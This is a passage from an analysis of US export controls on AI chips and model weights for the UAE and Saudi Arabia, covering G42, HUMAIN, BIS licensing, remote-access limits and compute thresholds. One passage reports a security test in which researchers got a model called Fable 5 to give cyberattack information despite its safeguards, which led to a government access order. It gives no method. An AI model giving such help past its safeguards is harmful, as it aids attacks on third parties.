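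Much less is known about HUMAIN than about G42. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department subjected both companies to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and mentioned partnership agreements with both governments. But its statement includes no Saudi promises on screening customers or on American operation like those the UAE published. G42 publicly gave up its Chinese suppliers before it got its chips. The statement doesn't mention Chinese suppliers, so it doesn't show whether HUMAIN made any promises about them.

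### Whether the conditions reach models

No published condition restricts the release of weights. The Commerce Department's announcements of the framework, the campus and the November approvals do not mention weights. Microsoft says its agreement with G42 covers the security of buildings and networks, checks on customers, data protection, export controls, technology transfer and responsible AI. A clause on responsible AI or technology transfer could deal with publishing models, but Microsoft has disclosed only these subjects, not the terms.

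The UAE Embassy's website comes closest to an exception, presenting the framework as a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". Securing a model here most naturally means protecting it from theft. American companies want to run their closed models in Emirati data centres, and a thief who copied the weights could use them without permission. A developer that publishes its own weights does not need to protect them from theft.

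G42's behaviour suggests that no secret clause bans open release altogether. When Microsoft announced its investment in G42, it also promised to offer Jais, G42's open-weight Arabic model, to Azure customers. G42 and MBZUAI released K2 Think in September 2025, more than a year after the assurance agreement took effect, and the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 two months later. A secret clause might still apply to much more capable models, or require G42 to notify American officials before a release.

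G42's tracking system is meant to show who uses the chips and whether they have permission. It was not designed to prevent the release of model weights. An approved customer could train a model on a monitored cluster and then publish the weights, and the records would show only authorised use.

In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar signed a broader declaration in San Francisco with the United States and seven other countries, again under Pax Silica. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the signatories intend to protect sensitive technologies, including software and manufacturing knowledge, especially where these could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. A sufficiently capable model might fit that description, but no Gulf model has been an obvious candidate so far, since stronger Chinese models are already free to download.

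The US government has also restricted models directly. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, The National reported, and the order took Fable 5 out of use in June 2026. A similar order would achieve much less against K2 Horizon because its weights are already public.

### The argument over selling chips to the Gulf

The critics mainly fear that the chips will be diverted to China. In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass several bills to tighten chip controls, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted such controls in the annual defence bill. Maxwell linked the pressure on Nvidia to reports that leading Chinese models had been trained on chips that China was not supposed to have. These reports are good evidence that some chips get past the controls, but they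 do not show that the chips passed through the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

The National (2025) reported defenders' view that fears of smuggling had been "blown wildly out of proportion", and found no sign that criticism of the UAE deal was gaining ground in the administration. Smuggling from a large campus would be difficult because an American operator would notice if many servers went missing. A disguised Chinese customer renting servers remotely would be harder to spot, so the defenders' argument depends heavily on customer screening, and the public can't check how well that works.

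Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to compliance in the Gulf, including checks on how customers use the chips, after the recent turmoil at the company. Closer attention would help, but Nvidia profits from the sales it would be checking.

A second objection is that the United States loses leverage when it lets computing power move abroad. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule addressed this concern by limiting how much computing power American cloud companies could place in one country. If Abu Dhabi hosted the 2.5 million advanced chips in Heim's estimate, the Emirati government would control the land and electricity on which several American companies depended. The campus would also be in a region where war is a real possibility. The State Department noted that the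 working group met in March 2026 "during the crisis in the Gulf".

The UAE's promise of matching investment partly addresses this. If the UAE keeps it, each new gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will come with another in the United States, but without a published timetable, outsiders cannot tell whether US construction is matching construction in Abu Dhabi. Washington has most of the leverage for now, because the chips it had approved for G42 by the end of 2025 would fill only a small part of the campus. That leverage will weaken as the campus fills up, although the UAE will still need to replace aging chips.

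Secrecy makes both objections harder to answer. American officials may know that G42 and HUMAIN are meeting every condition, but outsiders have to trust those officials, and the administration that monitors the companies also promoted the deals. Congress can ask questions and pass laws, but the executive branch decides on licences.

Defenders of the agreements argue that the Gulf will build data centres anyway and should build them with American technology. Mohammed Soliman is one of the main advocates of this view. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) presented the November approvals as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". In an earlier article that the UAE Embassy quotes, he argued that Gulf data centres aligned with American companies would add to American capacity and help it grow faster than China spreads its own AI technology across the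 Middle East, Africa and South Asia. The embassy also quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official, who doubted that the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and ready access to energy. McGurk now advises Cisco, which G42's chief executive counts among G42's American partners.

The best evidence for this case is G42's break with China. Al Otaiba has said the UAE is "not hedging" on American technology. It is less clear that the Gulf states would have turned to China if Washington had offered fewer chips. Chinese developers have gone to great lengths to get Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Huawei could not have supplied Abu Dhabi with comparable ones in large numbers. If so, the United States might have been able to demand more in return for its chips.

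Buying American chips also does not keep a customer on American models. HUMAIN won approval for its GB300s in November 2025 and announced humain-m3, built on a Chinese model, less than ten months later. Soliman's argument is stronger for hardware and cloud services, where a customer has to keep buying from its supplier, than for models that anyone can download.

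## Who may receive chips now: the UAE's exemption of July 2026 and Saudi Arabia's licences

Since July 2026 the UAE and Saudi Arabia have bought American AI chips on different terms. A few listed organisations in the UAE can get them without a licence, although the exemption for G42 and its cloud company Core42 expires in April 2027. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN still needs a licence from BIS. Since 19 November 2026, another rule has limited how much computing power data centres in either country can supply to Chinese companies. These rules affect which of the Gulf's model developers can own the chips they train on, but they do not restrict the release of weights.

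### The July 2026 rule

The UAE's move to country group A:5 took effect on 10 July 2026, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. Members of this group can get many sensitive goods without individual licences.

On its own, this move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE. According to the law firm Covington, countries outside groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 can generally receive the chips without a licence. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only recipients it had approved.

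A shipment is exempt if the final recipient and all the end users are on the approved-entity list. The buyer and any intermediaries don't have to be listed. Under the exemption, an unlisted dealer in Dubai could buy servers for G42, but G42 could not take delivery of servers that an unlisted company would use.

| Approved recipients in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the STA exception | Expiry date |
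|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) calls Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) one of the most favourable exceptions in the export rules. For the American companies, it covers equipment such as thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

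Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. They weigh American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record. The rule doesn't mention whether an applicant publishes powerful models, but the test is broad enough for officials to consider it.

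MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, got a weaker promise. BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving it, but Morgan Lewis points out that this statement appears only in the rule's introduction. MGX still needs a licence for each transaction.

The rule sets no security standards for the exempt shipments. G42 had its compliance procedures approved for the chips it was granted in November 2025, and Morgan Lewis expects such arrangements to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. But BIS can attach conditions to a particular shipment through a licence, which exempt shipments don't have. BIS can still use the expiry date to keep pressure on G42.

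BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connected the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy. The UAE's better status therefore does not depend only on how well it guards chips.

In July BIS controlled the strongest chips bound for the UAE through a worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. It repealed that requirement in November, but the controls on the UAE very probably continue. BIS described its new licence requirements as an addition to the current ones. The July rule also names the UAE in a separate requirement for weaker chips, and it would make little sense to control those but not the strongest.

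### Whether G42 will "become" an American company

The approval of G42 and Core42 lasts for 270 days. According to the rule's introduction, if the two companies have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean at least three things:

- **Incorporation.** G42 could register a company in the United States and move its business there. Its present owners could keep all their shares.
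- **Headquarters.** G42 could move its head office to the United States, or come under a parent company that has its head office there.
- **Ownership.** American investors could buy a majority of the shares while the company stayed in Abu Dhabi.

The second meaning fits the rule best. BIS describes the eight favoured American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", and its rules on Chinese companies also depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. This is an inference from the wording, and BIS could accept less or demand more.

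Even if G42 becomes a US company, it might still need BIS to act. Under the note that sets the deadline, the approval expires automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS", and the note does not mention becoming a US company. Covington reads the rule as letting the approval continue if the companies make that change. On a strict reading of the note, BIS would still have to publish a notice or add them to the list of American companies.

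G42 has considered selling shares, but had not announced a sale by early December 2026. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes a Bloomberg report that by September executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions, and its own statement welcoming the July rule does not mention ownership.

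Microsoft and Silver Lake already owned shares in G42 when BIS set the deadline, so American minority investment was evidently not enough. TNW concludes that export control now depends on who owns the company holding the chips, which is fair, at least for G42. It also concludes that ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew. That goes too far, because BIS can change the list at any time, and G42 can also apply to stay on it as an Emirati company.

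If the approval lapsed, G42 would presumably keep the chips it had but need licences for more. Amazon, Microsoft and the other listed American companies could still import chips for their own use in Abu Dhabi. A lapse would therefore harm G42's own cloud business more than its role as builder and landlord of the campus. A sale would have a different drawback for the UAE, because American owners could have a say in whether G42 helps to publish more models like Jais and K2 Think.

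### A ministry, G42, TII and MBZUAI

Suppose that four Emirati organisations each want to buy a rack of Nvidia servers and train or run a model on it.

A federal ministry can import the servers without a licence if its own staff will use them. The exemption does not cover contractors or grantees of government agencies, so the ministry should check before handing the machines to a private company. The rule does not specify whether agencies "of the UAE" include departments of a single emirate, such as Abu Dhabi.

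G42 can import the servers too, until 6 April 2027. Its entry on the list names G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. The rule extends the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries but has no such provision for G42's. Inception, the G42 subsidiary that helped develop Jais, is not named, so servers delivered to it for its own use would probably need a licence.

TII appears to need a licence to import its own chips, because the exemption excludes state-owned corporations. TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council, but its own model licence names it as a limited company, which suggests it is a state-owned corporation rather than a government agency. If TII works with government grants, the exclusion of grantees could also apply.

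MBZUAI is harder to classify because it is a state-founded university, neither an ordinary government department nor clearly a corporation. Any government research grants could make it a grantee. Its claim to the exemption is weaker than a ministry's, so an exporter that shipped it chips without a licence would be taking a legal risk. The rule does not name TII or MBZUAI, but both can ask BIS for a decision, which would override this reading.

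The UAE's two main publishers of open models therefore probably fall outside the exemption, but they can still rent computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the view in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. Amazon and Core42 are both on the list and rent out machines, and TII has rented from Amazon before.

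The owner of rented machines can refuse a customer, raise prices or ask what the customer is training. If BIS wanted to discourage the release of a powerful Emirati model, it could more easily pressure the cloud company than the university or research institute that made the model.

### Saudi Arabia's licences

Saudi Arabia has no approved-entity list. It is in group D:4, as the UAE was until July, and not in A:5. Bahrain has the same difficulty. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) listed it among the countries in the restricted groups without A:5 or A:6 status. Exports of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia need a licence, whether they go to HUMAIN or to an American company's data centre. Amazon, for example, needs a licence from BIS to import servers for its own use in Riyadh, but not in Abu Dhabi.

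It is unclear whether the US Commerce Department's approval of November 2025 covers all of the roughly 27,000 Nvidia chips that HUMAIN plans to install from late 2026. The approval is for computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, so stronger chips would use it up faster. HUMAIN may also have used part of it already. Its first order, announced in May 2025, was for 18,000 GB300s, and if the 27,000 chips are additional, the total of 45,000 exceeds the approval.

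BIS can attach different conditions to each new licence, which gives it more detailed control over HUMAIN than over a listed company. But HUMAIN has to plan buildings and power supplies before it knows when the chips will arrive.

Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's rule to serve as a template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, could find the template hard to follow, because the Saudi state would have to give up control of the company to make it American.

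### Chinese-owned companies and rented computing power

Two further rules apply in both Gulf states, including to companies on the UAE's approved-entity list. Listed companies are exempt from the licence requirement based on destination, but not from the separate requirements based on who uses the chips and for what purpose.

The older rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates the rule to November 2023. It applies wherever the recipient is located, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh needs a licence just as its parent in Shanghai does.

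Some companies had doubted whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes it as fully in force. But the rule covered deliveries of chips, not rented computing power.

BIS dealt with renting in its rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies a Chinese company with a "significant" volume of computing power, defined as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

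A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

For the GB300, which is at least twice as powerful by this measure, the limit is at most about 380 chips. That is less than 2% of the number HUMAIN plans to install.

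Data centre owners also have duties after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main ones:

- An owner that later starts supplying a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with the original export.
- Data centres that are networked to work as a single whole count together, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer across linked sites.
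- Owners that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which means until 17 February 2027. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions".

Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the limit could still change.

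The limit applies to the size of the cluster, not to how long the customer uses it. At 30% of their peak speed for 16-bit operations, 760 H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A Chinese developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a substantial model without crossing the limit, although not one that needed tens of thousands of chips. It could also rent from several owners whose data centres were not linked.

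In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. For the Gulf, the rule makes screening cloud customers a legal duty with a published threshold, whereas the chip agreements had left most of the details secret. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly.

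Governments also have a reason to enforce the rule. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could lower their export status or impose new licence requirements. The UAE has more to lose than Saudi Arabia because it has only just gained a better status.

### Testing the rules on HUMAIN and MiniMax

MiniMax's work on humain-m3 is a useful test of both rules. Whether it complied with them depends on who received American chips and who used them. Neither rule forbids a Saudi company from using a Chinese model.

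| Possible arrangement | Rule on Chinese-owned companies | Data-centre rule |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax trained the model on its own machines and delivered the weights | Applies to advanced American chips delivered to MiniMax, not to HUMAIN's | Does not apply to HUMAIN's data centres |
| MiniMax's staff trained the model remotely on HUMAIN's chips | Does not apply if HUMAIN kept the chips | Could apply above the limit if the access continues |
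| HUMAIN's staff trained the model with MiniMax's advice | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| HUMAIN runs the finished model for Saudi customers | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| MiniMax runs its own service from HUMAIN's data centres | Does not apply if HUMAIN keeps the chips | Applies above the limit |

The second arrangement is the hardest to judge. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. MiniMax would be using the machines, but on a Saudi customer's behalf. HUMAIN could argue that it was the real user, while BIS could answer that a Chinese company had direct access to the chips. BIS's argument would fit the wording better, because supplying computing power "to" a Chinese company is enough, even if it isn't "for" that company.

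The work may in any case have been too small to matter. Training humain-m3 on a trillion tokens of Arabic took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 760 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, could have done this at 30% of that speed in about a week:

1.4 × 10²³ ÷ (760 × 0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 620,000 seconds

HUMAIN also announced the model in September, more than two months before the data-centre rule took effect. Earlier work of this kind still carries some risk, however. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of older arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access.

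BIS already had a policy on training before November. Since May 2025, according to Covington, exporters may need a licence for chips used to train a model for a Chinese company if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An Arabic model for a Saudi company does not fit that description.

To apply the rules, an outsider would need to know where MiniMax trained humain-m3, how many chips it used, and who owned them. It also matters whether MiniMax's staff still have access to HUMAIN's machines, for example to finish the safety training that HUMAIN promised before releasing the weights. HUMAIN's chip licences, whose terms are not public, may also contain stricter conditions about Chinese partners than the general rules do. Without these facts, there is no basis for saying that HUMAIN broke a rule.

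The data-centre rule could still affect HUMAIN's next model. If HUMAIN wants MiniMax to train a much larger model on chips in Saudi Arabia, it will probably need a licence. It could avoid needing one by having its own staff do the training, or by letting MiniMax train the model elsewhere and deliver the weights.

### Congress and Nvidia

Some members of Congress want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Two bills introduced in 2025 show what this could mean for the Gulf:

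- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. It would cover chips for the UAE's approved companies as well as those that need a licence. G42 is already testing a system that monitors its chips, so it might have to change little. HUMAIN has not announced a comparable system.
- **The Remote Access Security Act** would give BIS explicit power to control remote use of American chips. The November rule instead works by controlling the export or transfer of the chips themselves. A clear power over remote access would make the rule harder to challenge in court, and would let BIS set limits that did not depend on a shipment.

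Neither bill is aimed at the release of weights. If Congress includes such measures in the defence bill, it may change their terms first.

BIS decides who needs a licence, so the recent leadership crisis at Nvidia does not change that. The crisis could still delay deliveries if it leads Nvidia to check its Gulf customers more closely. A delay would affect HUMAIN soonest, since it plans to start installing its new chips by the end of 2026.

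Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. G42's deadline comes three months later, and BIS does not need a vote in Congress to extend the company's approval or let it expire.

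## Which rules on weights would bind Gulf models

US export rules have had no entry for model weights since 19 November 2026. The previous entry covered only closed models, and no Gulf model came near its threshold. American researchers have proposed a much lower limit for an international agreement. Falcon 180B, K2-V2 and K2 Horizon's flagship all exceed that limit, and humain-m3 probably does too, mostly because of training that MiniMax had already done.

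### The American control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, mostly remembered for its chip quotas, also added model weights to the list of controlled goods as entry 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the entry to closed models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more. A company needed a licence to send such a model's weights to any country. The bureau would normally refuse the licence, except for 18 allied countries, which did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

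BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ because weaker models were already stored all over the world and controlling them would have achieved little. It accepted that compute was only a rough measure of what a model can do and left room for a better one.

The control also covered models trained abroad with American technology. If G42 or HUMAIN had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, the weights would have come under US export law even if no American had worked on them. A cloud provider that trained such a model for a Gulf customer was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. American companies had more freedom. Microsoft could have stored a frontier model in its own Abu Dhabi data centre if it met BIS's security standards, but G42 would have had little chance of getting a copy.

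BIS left several kinds of model out of the entry:

- **Published models.** Anyone could send these anywhere, however much compute had gone into them.
- **Models built on published weights.** These stayed exempt unless the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.
- **Closed models weaker than the best published one.** A thief would gain nothing by stealing them. This also meant that a strong Chinese release could have freed American companies to export closed models of similar ability.

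None of this would have applied to a Gulf model. A model the size of ALLaM 34B, which is closed, would have to train on about 490 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 33 times as many tokens as the flagship K2 Horizon model processed in its first stage.

Entry 4E091 never had much practical effect, because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply. In May 2026, GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not completed the steps to repeal it. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre rule of November 2026 removed the entry along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

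### Why BIS exempted published weights

BIS cited the state of the technology in January 2025 and the benefits of open models as its reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also said that open models could help small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies build products such as translation apps, and governments examine the risks for themselves.

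The technological reasons would no longer hold if an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations matched the best closed models. That would leave only the benefits, which BIS said outweighed the risks "for now". BIS also said that the government would keep watching for greater risks from open models.

The exemption also rests on a broader legal principle that US export rules generally do not apply to information its owner has made public without restricting how people pass it on. This is why textbooks and open-source software can normally cross borders without a licence. To control published weights, BIS would have to change or override that principle as well as write a new entry.

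K2 Horizon fits the principle easily, since Apache 2.0 lets anyone redistribute it. The Falcon licence is slightly less clear, because anyone who redistributes the model must also pass on TII's use policy. A strict reader could call that a restriction. BIS did not discuss such licences when it explained the exemption, but it would be odd to treat Falcon as secret when anyone can download it.

Under the exemption, a company with a closed model above the threshold could have escaped the licence requirement by publishing the weights, which is irreversible. BIS could reasonably expect American companies not to do this, because their weights are among their most valuable property. That expectation is weaker for a state-backed developer that publishes for prestige and influence and doesn't need to earn back the cost of training.

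### The order against Claude Fable 5

BIS can also restrict a model without writing a general rule. In the main example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model that customers use over the internet, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

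The government did not publish the order, but both sides confirmed it existed. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's statement that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

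The immediate cause was a security test in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found the same weakness and written code to exploit it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the Commerce Department had most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that a particular export needs a licence. Officials have often sent these letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named customers in China. The Anthropic directive covered all foreigners everywhere, which was unprecedented.

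On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter to Anthropic, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. The wording suggests that the department had treated foreign use of a hosted model as an export of the model. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had left access through apps and APIs unrestricted, even for the most powerful models.

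Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with new safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and send them to Opus 4.8. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What the order means for the Gulf

A government that relies on a hosted American model can lose access overnight, even if the model runs in a local data centre. The order applied to people wherever they were, so an Emirati official using Fable 5 through an American cloud in Abu Dhabi would have lost access just like one using it from Washington. The order made no reported exception for allies or partners, although four weeks later BIS gave the UAE one of its most favourable export statuses.

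*Fable’s Return and Fallout* predicts that countries will respond by developing their own frontier models or turning to less restrictive suppliers. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has argued that open weights protect against such cutoffs.

That case is good, but this episode tested it only mildly. Anthropic's other models stayed available, as Greenberg Traurig noted, so most foreign customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 and wait. For many tasks, that may have been better than moving to an open-weight model. Open weights would matter much more if the United States cut a country off from all leading American models, or did so for years.

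The order also sets a difficult precedent for anyone who publishes weights. The government objected to a model because people could get around its safeguards, and withdrew the objection when Anthropic strengthened them. MBZUAI could not apply the same remedy to K2 Horizon, because it cannot recall the weights or stop users from removing safeguards. If the government applied the same standard to a powerful open-weight model, it would have to act before release.

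Whether it could do so depends partly on where the weights are. The institute that builds K2 has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, and the Commerce Department could try to stop unpublished weights stored there from leaving the country. Weights stored only in Abu Dhabi would be much harder to reach now that entry 4E091 no longer exists. American officials would then have to rely on persuasion or on the Gulf's need for chips.

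### How much compute the Gulf models took

The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives a rough estimate of each model's training compute. BIS used the same calculation as an example in the Diffusion Rule, which also counted fine-tuning and, in some cases, the compute used to produce synthetic training data. The estimates below leave out compute for synthetic data, and those for K2 Horizon cover only the first training stage, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

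For K2 Horizon's flagship, with 23 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × 23 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Three limits on training compute are useful for comparison: 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest comes from the repealed American entry, applied here to published models as well. The lowest comes from a draft international agreement published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP.

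| Model | Developer's own training (FLOP) | Base model's training (FLOP) | Total above 10²⁴? | Further training above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 2.4 × 10²³ | No outside base | No | Not applicable |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No outside base | Yes | Not applicable |
| K2-V2 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | No outside base | Yes | Not applicable |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | No outside base | Yes | Not applicable |
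| K2 Horizon 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No outside base | Yes | Not applicable |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 9.2 × 10²³ | No outside base | Close to the limit | Not applicable |
| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | 2.2 × 10²³ | No outside base | No | Not applicable |
| ALLaM 70B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ (Llama 2) | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| humain-m3 | At least 1.4 × 10²³ | Not published (MiniMax-M3) | Probably | Yes |

No model in the table with a known compute total reaches 10²⁵, so a release threshold at that level or at 10²⁶ would cover none of them. K2-V2 has the highest total, at half of 10²⁵ and a twentieth of 10²⁶. Among the models trained from scratch, a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover Falcon 180B, K2-V2, and the 32B and 375B versions of K2 Horizon.

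Training compute is a poor guide to which of these models deserves attention. Falcon 180B used almost twice as much as K2 Horizon's flagship but is three years older and far weaker. The 32B K2 Horizon model also used twice as much as the flagship, because it has more active parameters (32 billion against 23 billion) and was trained on more text (22 trillion tokens against 15 trillion). A limit of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore have stopped Abu Dhabi from releasing Falcon 180B, which is obsolete, and the middling 32B model, but not the flagship, which is its best model.

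Developers could also stay under a compute limit by choosing a more efficient design. The 36B K2 Horizon, a mixture-of-experts model, took 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about an eighth of the compute used for the 32B model, and did only slightly worse on standard tests. A developer facing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably accept that loss.

Chips will not keep Gulf models below the higher thresholds for long. If each of the 27,000 or so Nvidia chips that HUMAIN plans to install runs at twice the speed of an H100, and training uses 30% of that speed, the whole group could reach 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks:

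10²⁶ ÷ (27,000 × 0.3 × 2 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.2 million seconds

To do this, HUMAIN would have to take every chip away from its customers and acquire far more text and experience than it has shown so far. But a threshold that looks remote today could apply to a Gulf model within the lifetime of chips already on order.

### Who answers for the base model

Whether a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would bind ALLaM 70B depends on how compute is counted. Meta used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train Llama 2, and SDAIA added about 2.5 × 10²³ to build ALLaM from it, for a total of about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A rule that counted each developer's compute separately would have let both go ahead, while one that counted all the compute behind a model would have stopped only SDAIA.

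For humain-m3 the local share is much smaller. Wallstreetcn reports more than a trillion tokens of Arabic training but no token count for the base model, MiniMax-M3. With 23 billion active parameters, MiniMax-M3 would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit at about 7.2 trillion tokens. K2 Horizon's flagship has the same number of active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so MiniMax-M3 very probably passed the limit too, before HUMAIN added any Arabic training. If MiniMax-M3 also used 15 trillion tokens, the Arabic training made up only about 6% of the total.

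Counting only the local work would solve this problem, but a developer could then train a model up to the limit, publish it, and let a partner in another country continue the training. The draft agreement's separate cap on further training would narrow this loophole. It would also forbid a repeat of humain-m3, if training a finished model on a new language counts as further training. TII's Arabic version of Falcon-H1 34B would stay under the cap, since training it on 300 billion tokens took only about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

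The Diffusion Rule was far more generous to people who adapt open models. Its allowance of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations was nearly 180 times what HUMAIN and MiniMax used to train on a trillion tokens of Arabic. BIS wanted companies to be able to fine-tune open models for useful purposes without worrying about export law. Such an allowance suits a rule that aims to keep the best closed models from leaking, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to stop progress at the frontier.

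Any of these rules would also be easiest to enforce against the most open developers. Anyone can check K2 Horizon's compute from its published data and logs. To check humain-m3's compute, an inspector would need records from MiniMax, which has no duty to give them to a foreign government.

### Limits based on capability

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. One version would allow the release of any model no more capable than the best open-weight model already available. BIS made a similar comparison when it exempted weaker closed models.

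Every Gulf model would probably pass. On the model card for K2 Horizon's flagship, IFM includes 17 tests with scores for both it and the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2. GLM 5.2 did better on 14 of them. The card also allows a comparison with closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM 5.2 | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
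| GDPVal-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,569 | 1,584 |
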